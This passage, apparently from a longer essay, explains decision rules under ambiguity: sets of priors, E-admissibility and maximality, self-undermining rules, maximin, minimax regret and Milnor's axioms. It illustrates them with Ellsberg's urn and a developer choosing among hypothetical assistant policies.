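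However, an evaluator who keeps a set of priors need not reject transitivity. If, under every prior in the set, policy A has a higher expected payoff than B and B has a higher one than C, then A also has a higher one than C under every prior. She does reject completeness and, if she is averse to unknown probabilities, the sure-thing principle.

### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg published the best-known objection to the sure-thing principle in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball at random, and the bets pay as follows.

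| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Red | £10 | £0 | £0 |
| Black | £0 | £10 | £0 |
| Red or yellow | £10 | £0 | £10 |
| Black or yellow | £0 | £10 | £10 |

People first choose between "red" and "black", and then between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". If the ball is yellow, both bets in the first choice pay £0 and both bets in the second pay £10. The two choices are otherwise the same, so by the sure-thing principle, anyone who prefers "red" in the first must prefer "red or yellow" in the second.

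Many people instead choose "red" and then "black or yellow", and no prior fits both choices. Preferring "red" to "black" requires black's probability to be below one third. "Black or yellow" wins with probability two thirds, so preferring it to "red or yellow" requires yellow's probability to be below one third. Black's probability would then have to be above one third.

They prefer "red" and "black or yellow" because they know the chances of winning, which are one in three and two in three. "Black" could have any chance from zero to two thirds. According to *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), Savage himself violated his own theory. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) explains a similar pattern in a two-urn example by replacing the single prior with a set of priors and valuing each bet by the least favourable prior in the set.

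A defender of the sure-thing principle will say that the yellow payment cannot matter, because both bets pay the same if the ball is yellow, and otherwise each bet pays what it would have paid without the yellow payment. This argument is strong if only the prize counts. Someone who also values knowing her chances can answer that she has a reason to switch, because the yellow payment changes which bet has a known chance of winning.

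### Keeping a set of priors

In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley proposed giving up completeness, the requirement that an evaluator be able to compare any two options. The evaluator instead has a set of priors and follows the unanimity rule, ranking one policy above another only if it has the higher expected payoff under every prior. If the priors disagree, the two policies are incomparable.

The developer who can't see half her traffic can still rule out many policies. Expected payoffs change linearly with the task mix, so she only needs to compare policies in the three extreme cases, where the hidden half is all one type of task.

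| Policy | Hidden half all routine | All unusual | All hostile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Specialist | 9.3 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Generalist | 6.825 | 6.325 | 4.825 |
| Cautious | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Compromise | 7.55 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Laggard | 5.85 | 5.35 | 4.35 |

The Specialist beats the Compromise and the Cautious policy in every column, and the Generalist beats the Laggard, so only the Specialist and the Generalist are left. Without mixtures, Pareto admissibility ruled out only the Laggard.

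When there are more than two policies, an evaluator can use a set of priors in two ways. The statistician Peter Walley favoured maximality, which rules out a policy if some single rival has a higher expected payoff under every prior. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed E-admissibility, which permits a policy only if it is best under at least one prior. For a set of priors $P$, the two conditions are:

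- $\pi$ is maximal if, for every rival $\pi'$, there is a $p\in P$ with $U_p(\pi)\ge U_p(\pi')$.
- $\pi$ is E-admissible if there is a $p\in P$ with $U_p(\pi)\ge U_p(\pi')$ for every rival $\pi'$.

A policy is maximal if it does at least as well as each rival under some allowed prior, which can differ from rival to rival, and E-admissible if it does at least as well as all of them under the same prior. In the table above, both rules leave the Specialist and the Generalist, but they disagree about the Compromise if the evaluator allows every possible prior. The Compromise is then maximal, because it beats the Generalist, the Cautious policy and the Laggard if all requests are routine, and the Specialist if all are hostile. It isn't E-admissible, because under every prior the Specialist or the Generalist is at least half a point better.

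Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues give a smaller example in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. One option pays 1 in the first of two states and 0 in the second, another does the reverse, and a safe option always pays 0.4. The first state has a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. For any probability in this range, at least one risky option has an expected payoff of at least 0.5, so the safe option is never best. But each risky option can have an expected payoff as low as 0.25, so neither beats the safe option under every prior.

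Supporters of E-admissibility can argue that taking the safe option is a mistake whichever prior is right. Supporters of maximality can answer that the evaluator doesn't know which risky option to take instead, and might do worse with either. If she may randomise, an even mixture of the risky options has an expected payoff of 0.5 under every prior, so both rules reject the safe option. Walley proved that the rules always agree if the evaluator may use all mixtures and the set of priors includes its boundary. Schervish and colleagues show that the rules can disagree if part of the boundary is missing.

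Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018) write in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* that when the set contains all priors, every act that no other act dominates is E-admissible. The Compromise is a counterexample if only single policies, not mixtures, count as rivals. Oddly, maximality with this set also keeps the Laggard, which the Generalist dominates. The two tie if all requests are hostile, so the Generalist isn't strictly better under every prior. Walley's own version of maximality avoids this by also excluding dominated policies.

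### Rules that reject themselves

Someone who finds the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn reasonable and someone who finds the sure-thing principle obvious may be unable to persuade each other. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, propose a test that relies on neither intuition. Suppose an investor doesn't yet know which decision she will face and must leave instructions for her stockbroker. The instructions, which they call a picking strategy, name one option for each possible decision. A strategy's payoff is the payoff of the option it picks in the decision she turns out to face. She can therefore compare strategies using her own decision theory, and check whether that theory permits the strategy of always following it.

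*Lecture 4* (Pettigrew, 2025) says that a strategy "picks for" a theory if it picks only options that the theory permits. A theory is weakly self-undermining if it forbids some of the strategies that pick for it, and strongly self-undermining if it forbids all of them. If your theory is weakly self-undermining, you should not let some of its followers choose for you. If it is strongly self-undermining, you should not let any of them choose for you.

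Pettigrew and colleagues apply the test to Γ-maximin, a worst-case rule that chooses the option whose lowest expected payoff over the set of priors is highest. They use Ellsberg's urn but add £1 to every payoff of the bets with unknown chances, "black" and "red or yellow". In the first choice, "red" has an expected payoff of £3.33, while that of "black" could be as low as £1, so Γ-maximin requires "red". In the second, "black or yellow" has an expected payoff of £6.67, while that of "red or yellow" could be as low as £4.33, so the rule requires "black or yellow".

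Now suppose the person is equally likely to face either choice. The table shows the average payoff of two strategies for each colour of ball.

| Strategy | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Red" in the first choice, "black or yellow" in the second | £5 | £5 | £5 |
| "Black" in the first choice, "red or yellow" in the second | £6 | £6 | £6 |

The second strategy is £1 better whatever the colour, because the unknown number of black balls cancels out. Γ-maximin therefore forbids the only strategy it would pick when comparing whole strategies, so it is strongly self-undermining in this case. Any positive bonus below £3.33 produces the same conflict. With a larger bonus, Γ-maximin would choose the second strategy's bets.

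Theories that use a single prior can also fail if they rank options by something other than the average. Many people have two preferences that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. They prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of £5 million, an 89 per cent chance of £1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10 per cent chance of £5 million to an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility permits both preferences by giving bad outcomes extra weight.

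To test such a theory, Pettigrew and colleagues consider an investor who has an 11 per cent chance of facing a choice between a safe £1 million and a stock that pays £5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. If the choice never comes up, she gets £1 million. Suppose that under her theory she should buy the stock if she faces the choice. Instructing her broker in advance to buy it gives her exactly the first gamble that Allais described, while instructing him to play safe gives her £1 million for certain. Under the same theory she should give the safe instruction, although she would buy the stock herself. If she should instead play safe when she faces the choice, they change the payment for not facing it to nothing. By the second Allais preference, she should then instruct the broker to buy the stock, although she would play safe herself.

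Expected payoff passes the test. If $\mu(D)$ is the probability of facing decision $D$ and the strategy $s$ picks $s(D)$, the expected payoff of the strategy is

$$\sum_D \mu(D)\,U_p\bigl(s(D)\bigr).$$

Choosing the best option in each decision makes every term as large as possible, so no strategy has a higher total. The proof assumes that the choice of option does not affect which state is true, so it would not cover, for example, hostile users who go wherever attacks succeed.

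E-admissibility is only weakly self-undermining. It permits all four bets in the urn, so every strategy chooses only permitted bets. But when an evaluator applies it to whole strategies, it permits only those that maximise expected payoff under a single distribution in her set. This excludes the strategy of betting on "red" in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second, as long as she could face either choice and learning which one she faces gives her no information about the ball.

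Maximality also excludes this strategy if the two choices are equally likely. But if the first choice comes up only 10 per cent of the time, maximality permits every strategy.

Pettigrew and colleagues have results of different strength for different rules.

| Rule | Result | Uncertainty about which decision comes up |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | Permits every strategy that picks for it | Any distribution |
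| Rules that permit Allais's preferences | Strongly self-undermining | Certain distributions, such as the 11 per cent case |
| E-admissibility | Permits only strategies that fit one distribution in the set | Any distribution or set of distributions |
| Maximality and Γ-maximin | Permit only strategies that fit one prior | A single distribution under which ties have zero probability |

For risk-weighted expected utility, they also calculated cases with two states, two options and various bell-shaped and skewed payoff distributions. The theory was self-undermining in every case they report with a power-shaped risk function, but they have no general proof.

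### Uncertainty about the next decision

An evaluator who refuses to name a single distribution over scenarios can also refuse to name one over future decisions. The general results for maximality and Γ-maximin require a single distribution over future decisions, so they seem to rely on an assumption she rejects.

Pettigrew and colleagues reply that it would be troubling if an evaluator had to abandon her rule, or her way of applying it, as soon as she had enough evidence for a precise distribution over decisions. In the urn example, which supports them, someone could toss a fair coin to decide which bets to offer. Even an evaluator who distrusts priors would accept that each choice then has a probability of one half, so she can't defend Γ-maximin in this case by refusing to assign probabilities.

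But this defence relies on a specially chosen situation, and Pettigrew objected to money pumps because failure in one such situation isn't enough to reject a rule that may do well elsewhere. The general theorem for maximality covers many more distributions, but it still requires the evaluator to have a single one, so it may not apply to an evaluator who represents uncertainty about decisions with a set of distributions. The result for E-admissibility avoids this objection because it allows such sets, but it rules out only some ways of using the rule.

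An evaluator can also pass the test by using no probabilities at either level. Pettigrew shows that the plain maximin rule, which ranks options only by their lowest payoff, permits itself. The decisions she might face include one in which every option has the lowest possible payoff in some state, so every strategy has the same worst case and maximin permits them all. Passing in this way does little to support the rule, because a theory that permits every option in every decision would pass too.

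The test also stops at the second level. Lin notes in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* that choosing how to choose is itself a decision, which also has to be made somehow, and so on without end. People do stop somewhere, and Lin asks what makes stopping rational. For a developer who has to write a policy before release, stopping at the strategy seems reasonable because that is what she will deploy.

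She may then be able to avoid the conflict through what philosophers call resolute choice, which means choosing the best strategy in advance and sticking to it, even when she would later prefer another option. In the urn example, a resolute follower of Γ-maximin would commit to "black" and "red or yellow" and receive the extra £1. But that strategy is also consistent with a single prior, such as one with equal chances for all three colours. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) raises a practical problem for resolute choice. Someone who maximises expected utility can work backwards from the last decision, while comparing whole strategies may be computationally intractable even for medium-sized problems.

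### When several policies survive

The developer with incomplete logs still has to choose between the Specialist and the Generalist, and neither maximality nor E-admissibility determines which she should deploy. Bewley suggested keeping the current option unless a rival is better under every prior. Under this rule, she keeps whichever policy is already running. Two companies with identical evidence may therefore deploy different policies forever.

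Levi used further tests after E-admissibility, including one for security, meaning how badly each option could turn out. If the developer measures security by the lowest score in any scenario, the Generalist wins by 3 to 0. Jansen and colleagues instead measure how large a part of the set of priors makes each option best, using either the width of that part or the largest cube of a certain kind that fits inside it. By the simpler measure of area, the Specialist is best in about 82 per cent of the developer's set. So a second test can favour either policy, and the area measure again comes close to assuming a uniform distribution over priors.

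She could also collect more evidence, for example by asking some business customers for permission to read their requests. This is often best, but Pettigrew and colleagues ask why it wasn't already on the list of options. If it was, she has to weigh its drawbacks against its benefits under every prior, and it may be incomparable with the other options.

When more than one option is permissible, tossing a coin to choose between them can be worse than picking a prior. Pettigrew uses the example of a bet that pays £10 if the tennis player Paolini wins her match. Suppose the price is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £10, and the bettor's probabilities of a win range from 20 to 60 per cent. She should accept any price below £2 and refuse any above £6. Between these limits, both maximality and E-admissibility permit either answer.

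If she tosses a coin whenever the price is in this range, she accepts half of these offers at an average price of £4. If she uses the middle of her range, 40 per cent, and accepts every price up to £4, she also accepts half of them but pays only £3 on average. The price falls in the range 40 per cent of the time, so the coin costs her £0.20 on average. For a range of probabilities from $a$ to $b$, the average cost in pounds is

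$$\tfrac54(b-a)^2.$$

The true chance of a win doesn't appear in this formula, so using the midpoint is better than tossing a coin under every prior in her set. For many of the individual offers, though, whether to accept depends on the prior.

Inconsistent choices can also be costly over a sequence of decisions. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a bookmaker offers a bet for £1 that pays £3 if Paolini wins, and later another, also for £1, that pays £3 if she loses. If the probability of a win could be anything from 30 to 70 per cent, each bet has an expected gain between −£0.10 and £1.10. E-admissibility permits the bettor to decline both, although accepting both would have earned £1 for certain. Supporters of E-admissibility reply that it permits this loss but doesn't require it. That distinction is fair, but the bettor still needs some way to avoid the loss.

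She can avoid it by choosing one prior from her set and using it for every decision. Under any single prior, at least one of the two bets has a positive expected gain, so she would never decline both. Pettigrew and colleagues call this coordinating how one resolves incomparability, and observe that E-admissibility requires such coordination when applied to whole strategies.

An evaluator who picks one prior from the set and acts on it behaves just like an evaluator who has only one prior, but her beliefs differ because she doesn't claim that the evidence supports her chosen prior over the others. Pettigrew and colleagues leave open how far this is from the view that a person must have one prior but may choose among several that fit the evidence. The difference could matter in a developer's safety report, where she could explain that she chose the Specialist using the 80/15/5 mix and disclose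 that the Generalist would be better under other mixes consistent with her logs.

### Whether a verdict can justify a rule

Arguments about these rules often start from a verdict, such as that "red" is obviously the better bet. The 2026 essay *How to not do decision theory backwards* argues that such a verdict cannot justify a decision rule. Saying that someone should choose an option means that there are good reasons to choose it, so the justification has to come from those reasons. In the essay's example, a friend plays a casino game because playing feels right, then assigns high probabilities to winning because he has decided that he should play. A developer makes the same mistake by assuming that more than two thirds of requests will be hostile because they feel sure about the Cautious policy.

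On this view, the reaction to Ellsberg's urn is still useful because it points to a possible reason for betting on red, which is that the chance of drawing it is known. The question is then whether a known chance is worth anything in itself. It may be worth something to a developer who has promised her customers a failure rate and must be able to defend the figure, but it is harder to see why it should matter to someone who only wants the £10.

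One objection is that strong intuitions may reflect good reasons that people can't yet state. The essay replies that intuitions are reliable evidence only where people have had feedback on them, and that people have little experience of discovering reasons that take years to put into words. It says that a good track record should be taken seriously, but that its author has not seen one. An engineer may well have learned from past releases which policies tend to fail, but she will have had much less feedback on whether to accept the sure-thing principle.

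The essay also defends incomplete rankings against a 2025 argument by Tarsney and colleagues. On the essay's summary, they argue that incomplete rankings violate an attractive principle about choices across several hypothetical situations. The essay replies that such a principle doesn't explain what makes one option better than another in the situation at hand. The developer left the Specialist and the Generalist unranked because half of her traffic was hidden, and a principle about patterns of choice gives her no information about that traffic. The essay accepts that the same reasoning would arguably undermine most money-pump and Dutch-book arguments.

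This reply is convincing when the other situations will never arise. It is weaker when the developer expects to make a series of decisions and can calculate how much she will lose by not coordinating them. The bettor who tosses a coin loses £0.20 on average under every prior she takes seriously, which gives her the kind of reason the essay requires, one based on consequences. A developer in a similar position has a good reason to use one prior throughout the series, even if she has no evidence that it is more accurate than the others in her set.

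## Worst-case payoff and worst-case regret

A developer who cannot defend any prior can still compare policies by how badly each could turn out. Maximin, the rule Wald studied, picks the policy whose lowest payoff is highest. Savage reviewed Wald's book in 1951 and, as Dominitz and Manski recount, objected to the pessimism of considering only the worst cases. He suggested what became known as minimax regret, which picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In symbols, the two rules are

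$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{s}\,u(\pi,s)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_{\pi}\,\max_{s}\,r(\pi,s).$$

They disagree about the five policies.

| Policy | Lowest payoff | Regret, routine | Regret, unusual | Regret, hostile | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Specialist | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Generalist | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Cautious | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Compromise | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
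| Laggard | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Maximin selects the Cautious policy, which always scores 4. Minimax regret selects the Generalist and ranks the Cautious policy last, because it scores 6 points below the best policy on routine requests. The Generalist scores 3 on hostile requests, which counts against it under maximin, but its regret there is only 1 because no policy scores above 4 on those requests.

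Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, suggests thinking of regret as compensation. If the developer had to pay users the difference in payoff between her policy and the best available one, her largest regret would be the most she might owe.

### Mixtures and least favourable priors

Randomising can reduce the largest regret further. If the developer runs the Specialist with probability $\lambda$ and the Generalist otherwise, her regrets are $3-3\lambda$ on routine requests, $2\lambda$ on unusual ones and $1+3\lambda$ on hostile ones. Raising $\lambda$ lowers the routine regret and raises the hostile one. The two are equal at $\lambda=1/3$, where both are 2 and the unusual regret is 2/3. The largest regret is then 2, compared with 3 for the Generalist alone.

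No mixture can have a largest regret below 2. Under a prior of one half routine and one half hostile requests, the average regret is 2 for the Specialist and the Generalist, 2.5 for the Laggard, 2.75 for the Compromise and 3 for the Cautious policy. Any mixture of these policies therefore has an average regret of at least 2, and its largest regret is at least as high as its average.

Under the same prior, the Specialist and the Generalist each have an expected payoff of 5, more than the other three policies. Both are therefore Bayes policies, and so is every mixture of them, including the one that minimises the largest regret. Statisticians call such a prior least favourable because it makes the lowest achievable average regret as high as possible.

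Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, describe the calculation as a game against Nature, an imaginary opponent who chooses the distribution of scenarios. Nature tries to make regret high in the regret version and payoffs low in the maximin version. The least favourable prior is Nature's best strategy, so it depends on which rule is used and which policies are available.

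Under one least favourable prior for maximin, every request is hostile. No policy can then average more than 4, so no mixture can guarantee more than the Cautious policy does. Any other prior under which the Cautious policy is best is also least favourable. A developer who follows maximin or minimax regret need not believe the corresponding prior.

### Milnor's axioms

The mathematician John Milnor examined rules of this kind by asking which general conditions each one meets. His study began as a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, *Games Against Nature* (1951). Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who characterised a rule of his own at about the same time, took his axioms from the statistician Herman Chernoff, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). Milnor's main axioms are:

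- Ordering: the rule ranks all the policies, and the ranking is transitive.
- Symmetry: the names of policies and scenarios do not matter.
- Domination: a policy that is better in every scenario ranks higher.
- Continuity: arbitrarily small changes in payoffs do not reverse a strict preference.
- Convexity: if two policies tie, an even mixture of them ranks at least as high.
- Column duplication: listing a scenario twice changes nothing.
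- Column linearity: adding the same number to every policy's payoff in one scenario changes nothing.
- Row adjunction: adding a policy to the menu does not change how the others rank against each other.

| Rule | What it breaks |
|---|---|
| Maximin | Column linearity |
| Minimax regret | Row adjunction |
| Expected payoff with equal weights | Column duplication |
| Hurwicz's rule | Column linearity, convexity |

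Hurwicz's rule scores each policy by a weighted average of its highest and lowest payoffs. Expected payoff with fixed unequal weights violates symmetry, because each scenario's weight then depends on its name.

Maximin is the only rule that satisfies one list of axioms, and minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies another, so no rule can satisfy both lists. Puppe and Schlag (2007), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, prove this type of result with slightly different axioms.

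TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) justifies column linearity on the grounds that a developer should ignore a bonus she receives whatever she does. Maximin violated this principle earlier, when adding 10 points to every policy's score on unusual and hostile requests changed its choice from the Cautious policy to the Specialist. Maximin's supporters can reply that a score of 0 on hostile requests may be a disaster while a score of 10 may not be, so someone who wants to avoid disasters can reasonably choose differently once the bonus is added.

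### A policy nobody chooses

Minimax regret violates row adjunction, so the policy it ranks first can depend on a policy that nobody would deploy. Suppose an engineer submits a sixth policy, the Guard, which detects attacks very well but refuses everything else, so its payoffs are 0, 0 and 10.

| Policy | Largest regret before | Largest regret with the Guard |
|---|---:|---:|
| Specialist | 4 | 10 |
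| Generalist | 3 | 7 |
| Cautious | 6 | 6 |
| Compromise | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| Laggard | 4 | 7 |
| Guard | – | 10 |

The best available payoff on hostile requests is now 10 instead of 4, which adds 6 points to every other policy's regret there. The Generalist's regret on hostile requests rises from 1 to 7. The Cautious policy's rises from 0 to 6, which matches its regret on routine requests, so its worst-case regret stays at 6. If the developer deploys a single policy, the minimax-regret choice therefore changes from the Generalist to the Cautious policy. The maximin choice is the Cautious policy in both cases.

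The Guard has this effect only because it beats every other policy in at least one scenario. Puppe and Schlag show that minimax regret satisfies a weaker version of row adjunction that applies only to new policies that are never the sole best policy in any scenario. If the Guard scored 4 or less on hostile requests, the Generalist would still win.

The developer is choosing between the Generalist and the Cautious policy, and adding the Guard changes neither policy's payoffs. This counts against the switch, even if the Guard makes the Generalist's 3 look worse by showing how much better an assistant could handle attacks. The rule is also easy to manipulate, because an engineer who prefers the Cautious policy can get it approved by submitting the Guard, knowing that nobody will choose the Guard.

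The earlier cycle, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, came from applying minimax regret to two policies at a time. When all three are compared together, each has a maximum regret of 10, so they tie.

### Dominated policies that tie

Milnor's domination axiom applies only when one policy is better than another in every scenario. Admissibility is stricter, and Gustafsson (2022) notes in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* that maximin and minimax regret can both violate it. Suppose the Guard replaces the Cautious policy on the menu. The Generalist and the Laggard then tie for the highest minimum payoff, at 3, and for the smallest maximum regret, at 7. Both rules therefore permit the Laggard, although the Generalist scores higher on routine and unusual requests and the same on hostile ones.

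Either rule can select a dominated policy only in a tie. If one policy dominates another, its lowest payoff is at least as high and its largest regret is no larger, so the sole winner under either rule must be admissible. When several policies tie, the developer can discard the dominated ones and choose among the rest. She can also discard dominated policies before applying either rule, because a dominated policy is never the only best one in a scenario, so removing it doesn't change the regrets of the other policies.

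The repair has a price, which Gustafsson's impossibility proof makes clear. Consider three policies and three scenarios about which the developer knows nothing.

| Policy | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Scenarios 2 and 3 are duplicates when only A and B are compared. Merging them gives A payoffs of 2 and 1 and B payoffs of 1 and 2, so A and B tie by symmetry. By column duplication, they still tie when the scenarios are split again. B and C differ only by a swap of scenarios 1 and 3, so they tie as well. By row adjunction, both ties hold when all three policies are compared together. Transitivity then makes A and C tie, even though C dominates A.

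Every rule therefore has some drawback. Maximin and minimax regret rank all three policies equally. If the developer adds dominance as a tie-breaker, C ranks above A but B still ties with both, so her ranking is no longer transitive. This matters little if she needs only one policy, since she can choose B or C.

Another repair, leximin, compares the second-lowest payoffs when the lowest ones tie, then the third-lowest, and so on. It ranks the Generalist above the Laggard but violates column duplication. For example, it ranks payoffs of 3 and 7 above payoffs of 6 and 3, but if the first scenario is listed twice, it ranks 6, 6 and 3 above 3, 3 and 7.

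Gustafsson concludes that all plausible rules, including equal weights, have the problem of depending on how one divides the scenarios. His conclusion relies on row adjunction, which supporters of minimax regret already reject.

### Between one prior and none

A developer who knows something about her future users can apply either rule to a set of priors $P$. For maximin this gives Γ-maximin, the rule applied earlier to Ellsberg's urn. For minimax regret it gives Γ-minimax regret, which picks the policy whose largest expected regret over the set is smallest:

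$$\max_\pi\,\min_{p\in P}\,U_p(\pi)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_\pi\,\max_{p\in P}\,\sum_s p(s)\,r(\pi,s).$$

Lim and Park point out that both rules reduce to familiar ones when the set of priors is as small or as large as possible. If the set contains a single prior, both rules maximise expected payoff, because the best achievable average is the same for every policy. If it contains all priors, the least favourable prior for each policy can put all its weight on that policy's worst scenario, so the rules become ordinary maximin and minimax regret.

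Contaminating a prior is a simple way to move between these extremes. Suppose the developer's best guess is the 80/15/5 mix, but she allows a share $e$ of it to be replaced by any distribution at all. The lowest expected payoff of a policy is then

$$(1-e)\,U_{80/15/5}(\pi)+e\,\min_s u(\pi,s).$$

| Policy | $e=0$ | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Specialist | 8.6 | 6.88 | 4.3 | 1.72 | 0 |
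| Generalist | 6.65 | 5.92 | 4.83 | 3.73 | 3 |
| Cautious | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Compromise | 7.1 | 5.78 | 3.8 | 1.82 | 0.5 |
| Laggard | 5.7 | 5.16 | 4.35 | 3.54 | 3 |

The Specialist and the Generalist tie when $8.6(1-e)=6.65(1-e)+3e$, which gives $e=1.95/4.95$, or about 39 per cent. The Generalist and the Cautious policy tie at 4 when $e=2.65/3.65$, or about 73 per cent. Under Γ-maximin, the best choice is therefore the Specialist up to 39 per cent, the Generalist from 39 to 73 per cent, and the Cautious policy beyond that.

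When $e$ is at most 39 per cent, the Specialist has the highest expected payoff under every distribution in the set, so even a developer who dislikes worst-case reasoning would choose it. Γ-maximin picks the Cautious policy only if she allows that nearly three quarters of her best guess could be wrong. In the missing-logs case, $e=50$ per cent and Γ-maximin picks the Generalist.

Under Γ-minimax regret, the Specialist remains the best choice up to a higher level of contamination. The Specialist's average regret under the 80/15/5 mix is 0.5, and its largest regret is 4. The Generalist's are 2.45 and 3. With contamination $e$, their largest expected regrets are therefore $0.5+3.5e$ and $2.45+0.55e$. Among single policies, the Specialist is best up to about 66 per cent contamination, and the Generalist is best above that. If the developer may randomise, the Specialist is best only up to 39 per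 cent, and a mixture of one third Specialist and two thirds Generalist is best above that.

### The case for regret

The economist Charles Manski, who has argued for minimax regret for two decades, values it because the largest regret measures how far a decision might be from the best one, and so how much a planner could lose by not knowing which scenario is true. A low payoff does not measure this loss when it comes from a scenario in which every decision does badly.

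He illustrates the difference with two treatments whose average payoffs are known only to lie within certain ranges. Suppose treatment A's average is between 4 and 5 and treatment B's is between 3 and 9. Maximin favors A because its lower limit is higher. Choosing A could yield up to $9-4=5$ points less than B, while choosing B could yield at most $5-3=2$ points less than A, so minimax regret favors B.

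The planner may also be able to give A to some people and B to others. Let $L$ and $U$ be the lower and upper limits of each range. Minimax regret then assigns B to the share

$$\frac{U_B-L_A}{(U_B-L_A)+(U_A-L_B)},$$

which is 5/7 here. If B turns out to be 5 points better, the 2/7 who received A lose an average of 10/7 over the whole population. If A turns out to be 2 points better, the 5/7 who received B lose the same average. The largest regret is about 1.43, down from 2. Maximin would still give everyone A. A developer could split her users between two versions of an assistant in this way if she were unable to tell which was better.

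Manski also prefers regret to the usual statistical tests in medicine. The tests allow a 5 per cent chance of adopting a treatment that is no better than the old one and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of missing one that is better, however much harm each mistake would do. The regret of a decision rule is the probability of a mistake multiplied by the loss it causes, so a 5 per cent chance of losing 10 points counts the same as a 50 per cent chance of losing 1.

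Maximin can also prevent a decision maker from learning. In the treatment problems that Montiel Olea and colleagues study, an official who follows maximin keeps the existing policy regardless of the data. Keeping it has a known payoff of zero. With normally distributed errors, any rule that sometimes adopts the new policy has some chance of adopting it when it is harmful, so the rule's worst expected payoff is negative. An official who follows minimax regret uses the data, because ignoring them could mean missing a large benefit.

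Minimax regret does not always give one answer. Montiel Olea and colleagues find that when the data leave enough doubt about the effect, infinitely many rules minimise the largest regret. These rules all randomise after some results, and they can lead to quite different policies for the same data. Montiel Olea and colleagues propose using the one that randomises least often, which an official may find easier to defend. Although Manski favours minimax regret, he and Dominitz do not claim that decision theory shows it to be more intelligent than maximin or expected payoff.

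### What robustness costs

A developer may know that her test results contain some information but not how much. Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, calculate what she should believe under the minimax-regret criterion. In their simplest case, she starts out thinking a claim is equally likely to be true or false, then sees one test result in its favour. The test is right with some probability $\pi$ between 1/2 and 1, which she doesn't know. If she knew $\pi$, she would now assign the claim probability $\pi$. If she assigns it probability $a$, her regret is $(\pi-a)^2$.

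The largest regret must occur at one end of the range, where it is $(1-a)^2$ for a perfect test and $(a-\tfrac12)^2$ for a worthless one. These two values are equal at $a=3/4$, so she should raise her probability from 50 to 75 per cent. Under maximin, she would plan for a worthless test and ignore the result.

With more results, the dangerous case is a test only slightly better than chance. After $n$ results, Nature's best strategy mixes a worthless test with one whose accuracy exceeds 1/2 by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. That margin is about the size of the random variation in the results, so the developer can't tell the two tests apart. Her largest regret therefore never falls to zero, however many results she collects.

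For any fixed test that is better than chance, though, she does eventually learn the truth. If she knew the test's accuracy, her error would shrink exponentially with $n$, but under minimax regret it shrinks only like $e^{-C\sqrt n}$ for some constant $C$, so four times as much data doubles the exponent instead of quadrupling it. With large samples she also consistently treats the evidence as weaker than it is.

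This seems a reasonable tradeoff if the tests might be almost worthless. If she has good reason to think they are at least 70 per cent accurate, she should exclude the weaker tests from her set, because including them slows her down.

### After the data arrive

Che and colleagues assume that the developer commits to a rule before she sees any data. Lim and Park examine what happens if she can change her mind. They call a rule dynamically consistent if the decision maker still wants to follow it after seeing the data. Maximising expected payoff under a single prior is dynamically consistent, but worst-case rules often are not, as Ellsberg's urn might suggest, where a decision maker using Γ-maximin rejects the strategy she had chosen by the same rule.

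One of their examples comes from the economist Jörg Stoye. A trial assigns each patient to an old or a new treatment by a fair coin toss, and each treatment either succeeds or fails. The minimax-regret rule adds the successes of the new treatment to the failures of the old one and adopts the new treatment if the total exceeds half the number of patients. Suppose 1,000 patients receive the old treatment and 550 recover, while 100 receive the new one and 99 recover. The total is $99+450=549$, and half of 1,100 is 550, so the rule keeps the old treatment even though its success rate is 55 per cent and the new one's is 99 per cent.

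Hardly any doctor would follow the rule here. To justify its choice after the trial, she would have to update a least favourable prior, and Lim and Park prove that every such prior puts all its weight on differences of about 2.3 percentage points between the treatments. The trial found a difference of 44 points, with a standard error below 2.

The example is less damaging than it looks, because the chance of fair coin tosses producing such uneven groups is below one in $10^{180}$. But Lim and Park also simulated trials with 1,000 patients and found a non-negligible probability that the rule rejects treatments that pass a standard test, especially when success rates are close to 0 or 100 per cent.

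Their other example does not depend on a freak event. An official has two studies from elsewhere, each with a standard error of 1. The effect at home may differ by up to 2 from the effect in the first study's population and by up to 1 from the effect in the second's. Under minimax regret, the official ignores the first study and adopts the policy only if the second estimate is at least zero. If the estimates are 5 and −0.05, the official rejects the policy, even though subtracting 2 for the difference in populations and 1.96 for sampling error from the first estimate still leaves a benefit of about 1. The two estimates differ by somewhat more than the assumptions about the populations allow, but chance could produce a gap at least this large up to about 7 per cent of the time.

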